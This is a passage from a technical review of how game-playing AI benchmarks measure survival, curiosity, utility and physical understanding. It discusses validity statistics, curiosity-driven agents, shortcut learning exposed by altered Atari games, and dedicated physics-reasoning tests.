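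Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argue that two measures of one trait by different methods should agree more closely than measures of different traits by the same method. One of their examples is a 1937 study of animal drives. Hunger measured with an obstruction box correlated 0.48 with hunger measured with an activity wheel. But hunger and thirst, both measured with the wheel, correlated 0.87, about as high as when the researcher repeated the same wheel test. The wheel scores evidently depended more on the apparatus than on the drive.

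G2U measures each of its three traits in only one way, so researchers can't use it to run the convergent test, which needs a second measure of each trait. They could, for example, also measure curiosity by the number of rooms an agent visits and utility by human judgements of success.

The correlations below, calculated from the mean scores of the 28 agents in the main results of *IPR-1*, still allow a weak form of the discriminant test.

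| Pair of scores | All 28 agents | Without IPR |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and curiosity | 0.11 | −0.16 |
| Survival and utility | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Curiosity and utility | −0.50 | −0.58 |

None of these is close to 1, so the scores are not interchangeable. Curiosity is the most clearly distinct, because the world models score high on it and low on utility, while PPO scores low on curiosity and high on utility.

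These figures depend heavily on which players are included. Human and random players score 1 and 0 on every level by definition, and adding those two changes the correlation between curiosity and utility from −0.50 to −0.17. The 28 agents include only 12 distinct methods, since eight models appear three times each.

Random error pulls correlations towards zero, so it can make two measures look more distinct than they are. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, criticise the 1959 approach partly because it uses raw correlations, which don't separate measurement error from real differences. Suppose we repeated the whole G2U evaluation and the new scores correlated with the originals at 0.5 for survival and 0.8 for utility. A true correlation of 0.70 between survival and utility would then appear as 0.70 × √(0.5 × 0.8), or 0.44, the same as in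 the table. Without repeated runs, we can't tell how much of the apparent difference between survival and utility is noise.

### Do agents get better at what they are trained for?

If the levels are distinct and the training works, the version of a model trained or prompted for a level should usually score best on that level. The table shows which version of each model had the highest mean score, with matches in bold. This comparison is calculated from the published results and doesn't appear in *IPR-1*.

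| Model | Best at survival | Best at curiosity | Best at utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | **Survival version** | Survival version | Curiosity version |
| DQN | Curiosity version | Survival version | Survival version |
| DreamerV3 | Curiosity version | **Curiosity version** | Survival version |
| V-JEPA 2 | Survival and utility versions tied | **Curiosity version** | Survival version |
| Genie | Utility version | **Curiosity version** | Survival version |
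| GPT-4o | **Survival version** | **Curiosity version** | **Utility version** |
| GPT-5 | **Survival version** | **Curiosity version** | **Utility version** |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Utility version | **Curiosity version** | Survival version |

The intended version came first in 11 of 24 cases and tied in one more. Chance would give about eight. Randomly shuffling the labels on each model's three versions would produce 11 or more matches about 14% of the time, so the overall result is weak evidence that the levels are distinct.

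Prompted models had seven matches out of nine, while trained agents had four out of 15. None of the five trained agents scored highest on utility when trained for it. In four of them, the survival version did. In the fifth, PPO, the version trained for curiosity had the highest utility of the three (0.609) and the lowest curiosity (0.190).

One possible explanation is that the training rewards didn't match the scores. Zhang and colleagues say they trained each version for its level, but the supplement to *IPR-1* describes the agents' networks without giving the rewards. If the curiosity reward was something other than the spread of CLIP embeddings, a PPO agent could have learned what it was rewarded for and still scored poorly on curiosity. Training may also have failed in many games. Or the games may link the levels, so that an agent trained to stay alive also collects points.

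Some of the mismatches are probably noise. For each of the five trained agents, the best version's survival score was at most 0.006 higher than the next best, and the results have no error bars. Using average ranks instead of mean scores reduces the matches to nine, plus two ties. Prompted models then match in six of nine cases and trained agents in three of 15, so the two groups still differ.

GPT-4o provides the best evidence that the scores respond to different behaviour. When it was prompted to explore instead of survive, its curiosity score rose from 0.039 to 0.368, while its survival score fell from 0.108 to 0.079 and its utility score from 0.302 to 0.186. Only the instructions were meant to differ. But this doesn't show that the survival score reflects physical intuition, since a model can play more cautiously without getting better at predicting where things will fall.

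Survival and utility are harder to separate in the smaller experiment on seven variants of Qwen3-VL-8B. Training with PPO raised survival, raised utility from 0.89 to 1.23, and lowered curiosity from 2.14 to 1.79. Across the seven variants, survival and utility have a rank correlation of 0.82. The main exception is IPR, which has the highest curiosity and utility but the third-highest survival. The evidence that survival and utility measure separate abilities is therefore much weaker than the evidence that curiosity measures something different from both.

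### Novelty, reward and human play

In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) studied the closely related question of whether general measures of behaviour agree with the game's reward and with how people play. They recorded seven agents: one that did nothing, one that acted at random, PPO trained on the game's reward, and two novelty-seeking methods, each trained with and without that reward. All seven played the Atari games *Breakout*, *Seaquest* and *Montezuma's Revenge*, and five also played a Minecraft task about chopping wood. This produced 26 pairs of agent and environment and more than two billion frames.

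To compare images, Matusch and colleagues shrank each frame to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness. They then counted how often each agent saw each simplified image and computed its input entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the fraction of frames showing image i. Entropy is high when an agent sees many different images about equally often, so it is related to G2U's curiosity score. They also measured information gain (how much the agent's experience reveals about what follows each action) and empowerment (how much its actions influence the next image). Human similarity is the number of distinct images that both the agent and human players saw, divided by the number that either saw.

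| Measure | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Game reward | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

Matusch and colleagues conclude that such measures may be better than reward for designing agents that behave like people. In their results, however, two of the measures failed a discriminant test. Input entropy is supposed to measure seeing unusual things and information gain to measure learning how the environment works, but their correlation was 0.95. Empowerment was more distinct, with correlations of 0.66 with input entropy and 0.55 with information gain.

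The correlation between reward and the three measures varied greatly by game. It ranged from 0.48 to 0.91 in *Breakout* and from 0.59 to 0.98 in Minecraft, but from 0.22 to 0.61 in *Seaquest* and from 0.00 to 0.19 in *Montezuma's Revenge*. These figures come from only five or seven agents per game, so each is very uncertain. In *Seaquest*, PPO earned about five times as much reward as random play with nearly the same entropy (12.7 versus 12.4). The agent with the highest entropy, 17.0, earned slightly less reward than random play.

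The agent that did nothing strongly affects these correlations because it scored at or near the bottom on everything. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the correlation between input entropy and human similarity is 0.83 with all seven agents but only 0.05 without the idle one, according to a calculation from the published values. In *Breakout*, it falls only from 0.96 to 0.80. The four active Minecraft agents earned almost identical rewards, so the strong correlations with reward there mostly reflect the difference between doing something and doing nothing.

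Campbell and Fiske's warning about shared methods applies here too. Entropy and human similarity come from the same simplified images, whereas the reward comes from the game. Some of the gap between 0.89 and 0.54 may be due to that shared method.

The idle agent is still a useful control. In Minecraft, it pressed nothing but had an entropy of 9.41, equivalent to seeing about 12,000 different images equally often. The random agent had the highest entropy in that game, which Matusch and colleagues attribute to its random camera movements. Looking around at random produces many different images without requiring any interest in how the world works.

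Novelty and reward had a correlation of 0.54 in this study, while curiosity and utility have a correlation of −0.50 in G2U. Both the measures and the agents differ. All the learning agents in this study used PPO, whereas G2U compares PPO with world models that explored widely and scored few points. A correlation across agents depends on how researchers built those agents as well as on what the scores measure.

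### Why curiosity earns points

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agent's only reward was the error in its own predictions:

rₜ = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

Here φ turns the next image into a list of numbers, and f is the agent's prediction of that list from the current image and action. Once the agent can predict what happens in one part of a game, the reward there shrinks, so it has to explore other parts to get more.

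Burda and colleagues also removed the signal that an episode had ended, because it can reveal too much about the game's goal. In *Breakout*, an agent that gets one point for every step it stays alive and nothing for dying can learn to score highly, so a test of survival there is very nearly a test of utility.

Even without this signal, the curious agents often did well. One version scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. Another, in which φ was a fixed random network, did so in 70%. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a curious agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

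In *Breakout*, curiosity can lead an agent to survive and score points. Each brick the ball destroys earns points and makes the remaining pattern more complicated, and so harder to predict. An agent that seeks new patterns therefore collects points as well. It also avoids dying, because losing the last life restores the original wall, which it has seen many times.

In many games, players have to survive to get further, and new enemies, places and levels appear as they progress. Burda and colleagues suggest that designers arrange games this way to guide players through them, which would explain why following curiosity often leads to points.

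Curiosity does not lead to higher scores in every game. Curious agents did worse than random play in *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*. When curiosity controlled both players in *Pong*, the rallies grew longer until the game reached a limit of the emulator and the background started changing colour at random. Long rallies prolong an episode, but they also delay scoring, because a player scores only when the opponent misses the ball.

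Games in which survival, curiosity and points call for different behaviour are the most useful for testing whether the three levels differ. In *Breakout*, training for any of the three may produce much the same behaviour. In two-player *Pong*, an agent trained for survival should keep the rally going, while one trained for points should try to end it. If G2U reported its three scores separately for these two kinds of game, researchers could check whether training for each level had the expected effect, which they can't do from averages over hundreds of games.

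### The noisy television

When curiosity is measured by prediction error, an agent can keep collecting rewards by watching a television that switches channels at random. The next channel is always hard to predict, even though there is nothing to learn. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this problem to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. An early solution was to reward the agent for reducing its prediction errors. Random channels never become more predictable, so watching them would bring no reward.

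Burda and colleagues didn't see this problem in their games, so they built a test for it. An agent had to cross a maze of nine rooms to reach a goal. When the only reward was at the goal, the agent never reached it, but with curiosity added it usually learned to reach the goal every time. They put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning became much slower, although some agents still learned to reach the goal with enough training.

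More recent methods reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), the agent carried the television around a maze and could watch it at any time. The paper compared RND, an established novelty-seeking method, with a version of it that also remembered past surprises. The television still produced the highest novelty rewards for both, but the version with memory was less distracted and did better at the task.

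G2U's curiosity score doesn't use prediction error, but it has a related weakness. An agent watching a television that showed random pictures would probably get a high score, because its frames would be spread widely across CLIP's space. Static might not have the same effect, since CLIP probably represents all screens of static similarly. Researchers could check whether an agent had learned anything by exploring if they tested its predictions before and after. The agent watching television would get no credit on that test.

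### Looking for hidden abilities in game scores

Researchers can use factor analysis and related methods to look for a small number of underlying abilities that would explain why some tests rank models alike, without assuming in advance that there are three. If G2U's levels correspond to three separate abilities, measures of survival, curiosity and utility from many games should form three groups. They might instead group by genre or controller.

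Studies of language models have begun to do this with smaller sets of games. *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (2025) compares interactive games with tests of specific cognitive abilities. Correlations between one game, Private/Shared, and the cognitive tests ranged from −0.04 to 0.98. Apparently, a game can rank models almost exactly as one cognitive test does and still have almost no correlation with another.

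*lmgame-Bench* (2025) compares eight models' results on games with their results on 20 established benchmarks, and breaks the whole table of scores into four hidden features. The paper interprets these as language and general knowledge, coding, puzzle-solving, and physical reasoning. The box-pushing game *Sokoban* depends on the puzzle and physical features, the courtroom game *Ace Attorney* mainly on language, and *Tetris* mostly on the puzzle feature. This suggests that a single game score combines several abilities.

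The labels need care, though, because the paper warns that this kind of breakdown has more than one solution and that the features need not have a clear meaning. The "physical reasoning" feature gets its name from benchmarks such as PHYBench, which tests reasoning about physics problems. Neither PHYBench nor *Sokoban* is a good test of physical intuition, which has to be fast, because both allow time to think.

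*lmgame-Bench* also tries to predict how the models rank in each game from their abilities in language, physics, vision, mathematics and coding. The predicted and actual rankings have correlations between 0.83 and 0.93 in four games, but only 0.30 in *Super Mario Bros.* and 0.25 in *2048*. The high correlations are less impressive than they look, because the formula for each game has six adjustable numbers and is fitted to only eight models. The paper attributes the ranking in *2048* mainly to mathematics and coding, but coding has a weight of zero in the formula for that game, and the formula predicts the ranking poorly.

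The failure in *Super Mario Bros.* matters most for G2U, because that game is the only one of the six in which the player has to time jumps over gaps and enemies. It might require an ability that the other benchmarks don't measure, perhaps physical intuition. But the scores were also so noisy that no formula could reliably predict a ranking from them. GPT-4.1, for example, averaged 2,126 over three runs with a standard deviation of 1,778. Researchers would need many more runs to tell whether the failure came from an unmeasured ability or from chance, and more than G2U's 12 distinct methods to work out how many abilities its games require.

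## Experiments that change a game's appearance or rules

An experiment on one game can sometimes show which ability produced a score, which correlations across many games can't do. Researchers change only one feature of the game and measure the effect on the score. If they change the ball's colour, a player who understands how balls bounce should do about as well as before, once the player has found the ball. If they weaken gravity, the same player should overshoot a few jumps and then adjust. A player who has only memorised which button to press for each picture may fail both tests. The CoinRun experiment with the displaced coin used this method to test which goal the agent had learned, rather than its grasp of physics.

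A lower score means little if the change also made the game harder. Some researchers have therefore made games easier, by removing the enemies or stopping the traffic, so that extra difficulty is less likely to explain a failure.

### What people lose when familiar cues disappear

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, ran this kind of experiment on people. They built a platform game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and a pink monster. They also made versions that hid or altered something people normally rely on, without changing the shortest route. A new group of 120 people, recruited online, played each version. The researchers told players to finish quickly using the arrow keys, but didn't mention the goal.

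| Version | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 |
| Whole screen rotated, so that things fall sideways | About 3 |
| Arrow keys reversed | About 3 |
| Ladders that need alternating left and right presses | 3.6 |
| Plain blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Misleading objects, such as coins for monsters | 6.1 |
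| As above for empty space, with every platform and ladder different | 7.6 |
| Plain blocks, with decoys everywhere | 7.7 |
| All the visual cues about objects hidden | 20 |

The most useful knowledge was very general, namely that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike. Knowing what a key or a spike is came next, and was about as useful as knowing which surfaces can be walked on or climbed. Recognising objects also helped people work out what to do. In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 did so when both were plain blocks.

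Gravity is the most clearly physical item on the list, and rotating it added only about 1.2 minutes to people's time. Knowing which surfaces will support a character is also partly physical, and so is the idea of an object, since infants of about two months already expect objects to move as connected wholes. Still, people's speed in this game seems to have depended more on interpreting the picture than on knowing which way things fall.

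The gravity result probably understates how much physical intuition matters. Objects in the rotated game still fell in one consistent direction, so players only had to learn which one. They would have struggled much more if objects had fallen in random directions. Some of the delay may also have come from the controls, if the arrow keys didn't rotate with the picture.

To check whether the altered pictures were simply harder to process, Dubey and colleagues also trained a reinforcement-learning agent on versions of a smaller game. Hiding the objects' meanings, the objects themselves or the walkable surfaces did not significantly change how long the agent took to learn. Removing visual similarity nearly doubled the number of actions it needed, probably because its neural network treats similar patches of an image alike. The agent started with no previous experience, so these results don't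 show that a trained agent would cope with the same changes.

Experience can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 people assumed that a princess was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. An agent moving at random found hidden rewards on the way and earned almost four times as much. This supports the suspicion that people can score badly on exploration because they think they already know where to go.

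### Breakout with the paddle moved

In *Schema Networks*, published a year earlier, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) tested whether agents trained on *Breakout* could play altered versions without more training. They compared A3C, a standard reinforcement-learning method, with their own system, the Schema Network, which learns short rules that predict an object's next state from nearby objects and the player's action. To choose a move, the network works backwards from a reward to the actions that would produce it.

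One altered version of *Breakout* raised the paddle by a few pixels. Another put a wall in the middle of the screen, so the player had to aim around it. The Schema Network averaged 36.3 points in the standard game, 41.4 with the raised paddle and 35.2 with the wall. A3C averaged 0.6 with the raised paddle and 9.6 with the wall. When it also received the positions and shapes of objects, it averaged 11.1 and 8.0.

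Kansky and colleagues conclude that A3C hadn't learned that its actions control the paddle and that the paddle controls the ball. The evidence is incomplete. A3C had trained on only 200,000 frames, so it may already have been a weak player in the standard game. They don't report its score there, so readers can't tell how much of the low score came from the change in the paddle's position.

Another experiment with the Schema Network tested whether agents had learned what causes a reward. Bricks of six colours gave a point and bricks of two colours took one away. During training the harmful bricks appeared in random places, but in the test they filled one half of the wall. A player who had learned what the colours meant should have aimed at the other half. The Schema Network averaged 5.8 points, while A3C averaged 1.6 with the object information and −3.8 without it. Scores varied widely between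 episodes. Still, the experiment comes closer to testing goal-directed reasoning than an ordinary *Breakout* score does, because the agent had to use what it knew about rewards to choose a target.

The Schema Network also had considerable help, because it received objects instead of raw images and the game was fully predictable. Its results show that an agent with an explicit model of a game's rules can handle a new layout, provided something else has already identified the objects.

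### The Pong agents that watched the wrong paddle

In the Atari game *Pong*, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. The computer-controlled opponent follows the ball up and down, so its paddle is usually at about the same height as the ball, and an agent can return many shots by copying the opponent's position. This is an example of shortcut learning, in which a system relies on a superficial pattern that happens to work in its training data and fails when that pattern no longer holds.

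In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) changed Pong so that the position of the opponent's paddle no longer reveals where the ball is. Atari's game code isn't publicly available, so they changed numbers in the console's memory while the game ran. Their program tracks the ball and, whenever the ball is heading towards the agent, holds the opponent's paddle where it last hit the ball. The ball behaves as before, and the opponent is no better than it was.

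Scores in *Pong* run from −21 to 21:

| Player | Original game | Opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained on the original | 16.0 | −12.6 |
| PPO, trained on the altered game | Not reported | 18.1 |
| People | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Random play | Not reported | −20.1 |

PPO went from winning easily to losing badly. The retrained agent's score of 18.1 shows that the altered game was winnable and that the screen still contained all the necessary information. A visual check of the original agent might have missed the problem, because maps of the parts of the screen that influenced its decisions highlighted the ball and both paddles, which made it look as though the agent was following the ball.

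People's play hardly changed, but they were losing badly from the start, and even after PPO's performance collapsed, it was about as good as they were. The human averages may come from as few as three people. The experiment shows that PPO depended on the opponent's behaviour in a way people didn't, but it doesn't show that people were better at *Pong*.

The experiment also doesn't fully prove that PPO was copying the other paddle. A motionless opponent makes the screen look unlike anything in training, and a neural network may respond badly to any unfamiliar picture. Researchers could separate the two explanations by moving the opponent's paddle to a false height. An agent that copies the paddle should miss the ball in a predictable direction, while one thrown off by the unfamiliar picture should miss in no particular pattern.

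Agents don't always learn the shortcut, either. A larger study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025), tested six reinforcement-learning methods on the same altered *Pong*. Five fell from winning to losing scores, but IMPALA, a method designed for training on many machines at once, dropped only from 9 to 6.

### Easier games, lower scores

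Blüml and colleagues tested these methods in 17 Atari games, with one to four altered versions of each. The table shows scores before and after some of the changes.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout*, all bricks red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| *Breakout*, paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| *Space Invaders*, shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
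| *Freeway*, all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| *Freeway*, all cars stopped at the edge | 27 → 6 | 31 → 39 | 33 → 11 |
| *Kangaroo*, no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| *Star Gunner*, flying enemies stand still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

Blüml and colleagues interpret the drops in score as evidence that the agents never learned the right reasons for their actions. The *Space Invaders* result fits this interpretation well. Moving the shields three pixels barely changes the game, and many people wouldn't notice, but DQN lost nearly 90% of its points. Its original score must have depended heavily on the exact layout.

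Scores in *Breakout* collapsed when the paddle and ball were recoloured, even though the physics stayed the same. The failure could be entirely visual, because an agent that can't find the ball can't use anything it knows about bouncing. Blüml and colleagues' tests of agents that receive information about objects instead of ordinary images support this explanation for colour changes. New colours barely affected these agents, but most changes to how a game worked still hurt them badly. The best of them, which used decision trees, lost less than 30% in nine of 15 games.

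In *Freeway*, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. Stopping the cars should make crossing trivial, but DQN never got across. It may have learned to wait for a car to drive past, which works only when cars are moving. If so, it failed because it couldn't revise an expectation about how cars move that was correct in the original game. The results also depended on where the cars stopped. PPO did very badly in one version and better than in normal traffic in the other, while IMPALA did the reverse. Testing an agent on one altered version of a game is clearly not enough to judge its understanding.

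In *Kangaroo*, the player is a mother kangaroo trying to reach her joey, but she also earns points for punching monkeys. Delfosse and colleagues found that punching earned agents 4.5 times as many points as pursuing the goal in the game's manual, so removing the monkeys took away the agents' main source of points. People understood that they should rescue the joey, and without the monkeys their average score rose from 2,344 to 12,200.

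This is good evidence that the agents hadn't learned to rescue the joey, but we can infer little from it about their physical abilities. Even PPO agents trained in the version without monkeys scored 0. Without monkeys, the game was easier for someone who knew the goal but harder for an agent that had to find it by trial and error. When Delfosse and colleagues started the agent on a random floor, sometimes closer to the joey, it learned to reach the joey.

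A large drop in score shows that the agent's high score in the original game depended on something the researchers changed, so the agent can't play every reasonable version of the game. But the drop doesn't identify the missing ability, which could be recognising objects, understanding the goal, breaking a habit or anticipating motion. A steady score is ambiguous too. PPO's score may have held up with the red bricks because it can keep the ball in play without paying much attention to them.

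### Do people cope better?

To compare agents with people, Blüml and colleagues tested about 130 players on 15 games, using one altered version of each. Each person practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played the altered version for 15. The average human score rose from the original to the altered version in 13 games and fell in two, *Bank Heist* and *Ms. Pac-Man*. IMPALA lost more than half its performance in ten of the 15 games, and the other methods generally did worse.

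Human performance fell slightly in *Bank Heist*, where the change added police cars that constantly chase the player, so the game probably didn't become easier. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the new maze may have disrupted routes that people had memorised, although fatigue could also explain the drop.

People also depend on familiar cues. In a platform game that Dubey and colleagues built, players took about 11 times as long when all the visual cues about objects were hidden, and many said they could finish only by memorising the level. These players had physical intuition and still slowed down, so a collapse in an agent's performance after *Breakout* is repainted doesn't prove that the agent has none.

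The reply works less well for changes that hide nothing. The shields in *Space Invaders* were still visible after they moved, and so was the ball in *Pong*. People also recover, whereas the Atari agents kept failing episode after episode. In the platform game, players who lost one kind of cue typically finished within eight minutes.

That last difference is partly a result of how the experiments were designed. The agents' policies were fixed during testing, so they couldn't learn as they played, while people could learn throughout their 15 minutes with the altered game. People also always played the original first, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. A fairer comparison would let the agents continue training and measure how long each player took to recover. PPO reached 18.1 in the altered *Pong* when trained on it, which shows that such an agent can learn the new game,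 but it trained for ten million frames, far more than anyone sees in 15 minutes.

These agents had trained on one game at a time, so the results don't directly apply to prompted vision-language models such as GPT-5. Those models' training data includes keys, ladders and monsters, so replacing these objects with plain blocks would probably make the models play worse, as it did with people. Recolouring the paddle might matter much less. The most informative experiment would test the same model on both kinds of change, with the same instructions and controls.

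### Changing the physics in G2U

The closest experiment in G2U compares groups of different games instead of altering one game. Zhang and colleagues sorted games by their main physical mechanism and trained a separate world model on each of four 20-game groups: projectile motion, gravity, inertia and impulse (a sudden push). They then tested every model on games it hadn't trained on, some with the same mechanism and some with a different one.

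The score is the cosine similarity between the model's predicted features for the next frame and the actual ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Bold marks the cases where the training and test games shared a mechanism.

| Training games | Projectile tests | Gravity tests | Inertia tests | Impulse tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projectile | **0.98** | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Gravity | 0.96 | **0.98** | 0.82 | 0.96 |
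| Inertia | 0.83 | 0.90 | **0.92** | 0.91 |
| Impulse | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.99 | **0.97** |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that predictions are usually better when the physics matches, with inertia as a notable exception. The averages are consistent with this, at 0.96 with matching physics and 0.93 without. But the matching model scored highest on its own only on projectile games. It tied with the model trained on projectiles on gravity and impulse games, and came third on inertia games.

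One suggestion is that projectile and impulse games may already teach a model about inertia. This is plausible, because a flying projectile also keeps moving unless something stops it. However, the model trained on inertia games was also the worst of the four on every other kind of game, so its 20 training games may just have been less useful. Games with matching physics often look alike, so familiar scenery could also have helped.

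Zhang and colleagues take the result as a sign that PhysCode, the set of 256 action codes that IPR uses instead of button presses, captures reusable physical mechanisms. But the supplement to *IPR-1* seems to describe the models in this experiment as using written labels such as "jump" and "shoot". If so, the experiment provides little evidence about PhysCode.

A model that predicts a game accurately may still play it badly. V-JEPA 2, one of the world models used in these prediction experiments, averaged less than 0.2 on utility when it played. Most of a game's screen also stays the same from one frame to the next, so a model that predicted no change at all might get a high similarity score, but the comparison doesn't include such a model. The training footage came from random play, which may rarely get beyond the easiest parts of a game.

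The supplement also includes a comparison based on G2U's labels for its games. Training on games that differed from the test games in viewpoint, genre or causal mechanism tended to help. Differences in physical principle or in how demanding the controls were often caused negative transfer, where earlier training makes performance worse. The supplement likens this to interference in human learning, where an old habit gets in the way of a new one.

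This is modest evidence that training taught the system something about motion. If it had learned only what games look like, a new viewpoint should have disrupted it at least as much as new physics. But a person with good physical intuition who sees a character fall more slowly than expected will adjust the next jump. A system that does worse because of what it learned elsewhere may have acquired habits suited to one kind of physics instead of a general ability to work out how things move.

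The result also partly conflicts with the experiment on four mechanisms, where training on projectile games worked well for all four. The supplement's discussion doesn't name the score behind its comparison, so the two results may not be based on the same measure. A cleaner test would apply HackAtari's method to G2U's console games, which also run in emulators. Researchers could find the memory values that control a character's fall in one platform game, halve the downward acceleration, and count how many jumps IPR needs before it starts landing them again.

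## Tests built to isolate physical understanding

An agent killed by a falling block may not have seen it, may not have expected it to fall, or may have moved too late. Altering the game can reveal what an agent depends on, but the agent still has to see, predict and react at once. Some researchers have therefore built tests from scratch that remove one or more of these demands. Some allow unlimited time to think, and others require no action.

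### Puzzles with a single move

*PHYRE* (Bakhtin, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2019) presents puzzles made of simple shapes, mostly balls and bars, in a flat world with gravity, friction and collisions. A typical goal is to make a green ball touch a blue one for at least three seconds. In the simpler version, the player chooses the position and size of one red ball, then watches what happens. After a failed attempt, the scene resets and the player can try again, up to 100 times. Quick reactions don't help, and colours show which objects have to touch, so the player doesn't have to discover the goal.

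The score favours players who need few attempts. If sₖ is the percentage of puzzles the player solves within k attempts, then

score = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ, where wₖ = log(k + 1) − log k

A player scores 100 for solving a puzzle on the first attempt, 85 on the second, 50 on the tenth and 0.2 on the hundredth.

The puzzles come from 25 templates, each with 100 layouts. Bakhtin and colleagues trained a DQN agent on some puzzles and tested it on others. Within ten attempts, it solved 81.4% of new layouts from familiar templates, but only 34.5% of puzzles from new templates. Random placement solved about 7% of each kind. Much of what the agent learned evidently applied to the templates it trained on and not to falling and colliding objects in general.

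Another of their agents ignored the scene and tried placements from a fixed list, starting with those that had succeeded most often in training. It solved 15.2% of puzzles from new templates, so an agent can double the random score without understanding anything about the scene.

The Virtual Tools game is similar, but the player chooses one of three oddly shaped objects and drops it into the scene to get a red object into a green area. In *Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning*, Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum (2019) gave 94 people 14 levels each. On average, people solved 81% of the levels and made 4.5 attempts at each. A DQN agent trained on 4,500 randomly generated levels did barely better than guessing.

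Allen and colleagues also built a model of how people solve these puzzles. It considers placing a tool above or below a movable object, runs four slightly inaccurate simulations of the result, and uses both imagined and real outcomes to decide what to consider next. When they removed any of these three parts, the model matched people's progress less well. (In a second experiment with ten new levels, removing the last part made no reliable difference.)

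Solving such a puzzle takes more than prediction. A player who could perfectly predict the effect of any placement might still never think of the right one. In one level, the easy way to tip a ball out of a container was to put a tool underneath. Many people tried to tip the container from above and took longer than the model, but probably not because they understood gravity less well.

### Puzzles that depend on timing

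Both of these games leave out timing, because the player acts before anything moves. *I-PHYRE* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents 40 games in which the player removes grey blocks, one after another, so that every red ball drops into a hole. In one game, removing the block beside the ball makes the ball roll to the right, and the player must then remove the block below at the right moment. If the player removes the lower block first, the ball falls straight down and misses the hole.

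Agents trained on the basic games and were then tested on three new groups of games without further training. The human figures come from 46 people who had up to five attempts at each game and 15 seconds per attempt.

| Group | What it adds | Human success |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Ten physical ideas, such as a seesaw, a spring and a pendulum | 92.4% |
| Noisy | Extra blocks that the player can ignore | 90.0% |
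| Compositional | Two basic games or ideas combined | 82.8% |
| Multi-ball | At least two balls to guide | 82.8% |

One reinforcement-learning agent averaged 862 points on the basic games, close to the human average of 898 and far above the 360 for random play. It did just as well when Li and colleagues moved the objects slightly. But the agents fell well behind people in the compositional and multi-ball games, where they had to combine what they had learned or follow several objects at once. These games are a harder test of transfer than new layouts of a familiar puzzle.

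The agents received a list of objects and their positions instead of an image, so errors in visual perception can't explain their failures. Li and colleagues divided the failures into two kinds: removing blocks in a different order from the best known solution, and using that order with the wrong timing. Timing accounted for 56% of failures for PPO and between 48% and 68% for two other methods. Some of these agents chose all their removal times before the game began, so they couldn't have reacted too slowly. Their bad timing suggests that they misjudged when the ball would arrive.

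Not every game in the set is informative. In the simplest one, "support", random play averaged 977.6 points and people averaged 976.0.

### Surprise at impossible events

Infants can't explain what they expect, so psychologists show them a possible event and an impossible one and measure which they look at longer. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) adapted this method to V-JEPA, a predecessor of the V-JEPA 2 model in G2U. They measured surprise as the difference between the frame descriptions V-JEPA predicts and the actual ones. Surprise should be higher if a ball rolls behind a screen and never comes out than if it reappears on the other side.

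V-JEPA's surprise was higher for the impossible video in 98% of video pairs from IntPhys, an established test of this kind. In two other tests the figures were 66% and 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Garrido and colleagues also tested untrained copies of the network. On videos about whether objects have enough support, these still averaged 58.4%, presumably because the possible and impossible videos differed in some superficial way. The trained networks reached 98.1%, which is strong evidence that they learned something about support from training.

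V-JEPA did well on tests of whether hidden objects continue to exist, but no better than untrained networks on tests of whether solid objects can pass through each other, or on collisions, which matter a great deal in games. It also has no way to take an action into account when it predicts, so a good result doesn't show that it could predict what would happen if an agent jumped.

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder to pass with superficial cues. Each scene has four videos. In one scene, a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick on it, and either changes course or rolls straight on. The only possible videos are the one where the ball changes course with the brick there and the one where it rolls straight on without the brick. A model that labels every video with a brick impossible, or every video where the ball changes course, will therefore be right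 exactly half the time.

V-JEPA scored 53.8% on the new test, V-JEPA 2 scored 57.5%, and four multimodal language models scored between 52% and 56%. People scored 96.4%. The model figures are the best of several runs with different settings, so they are slightly high. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

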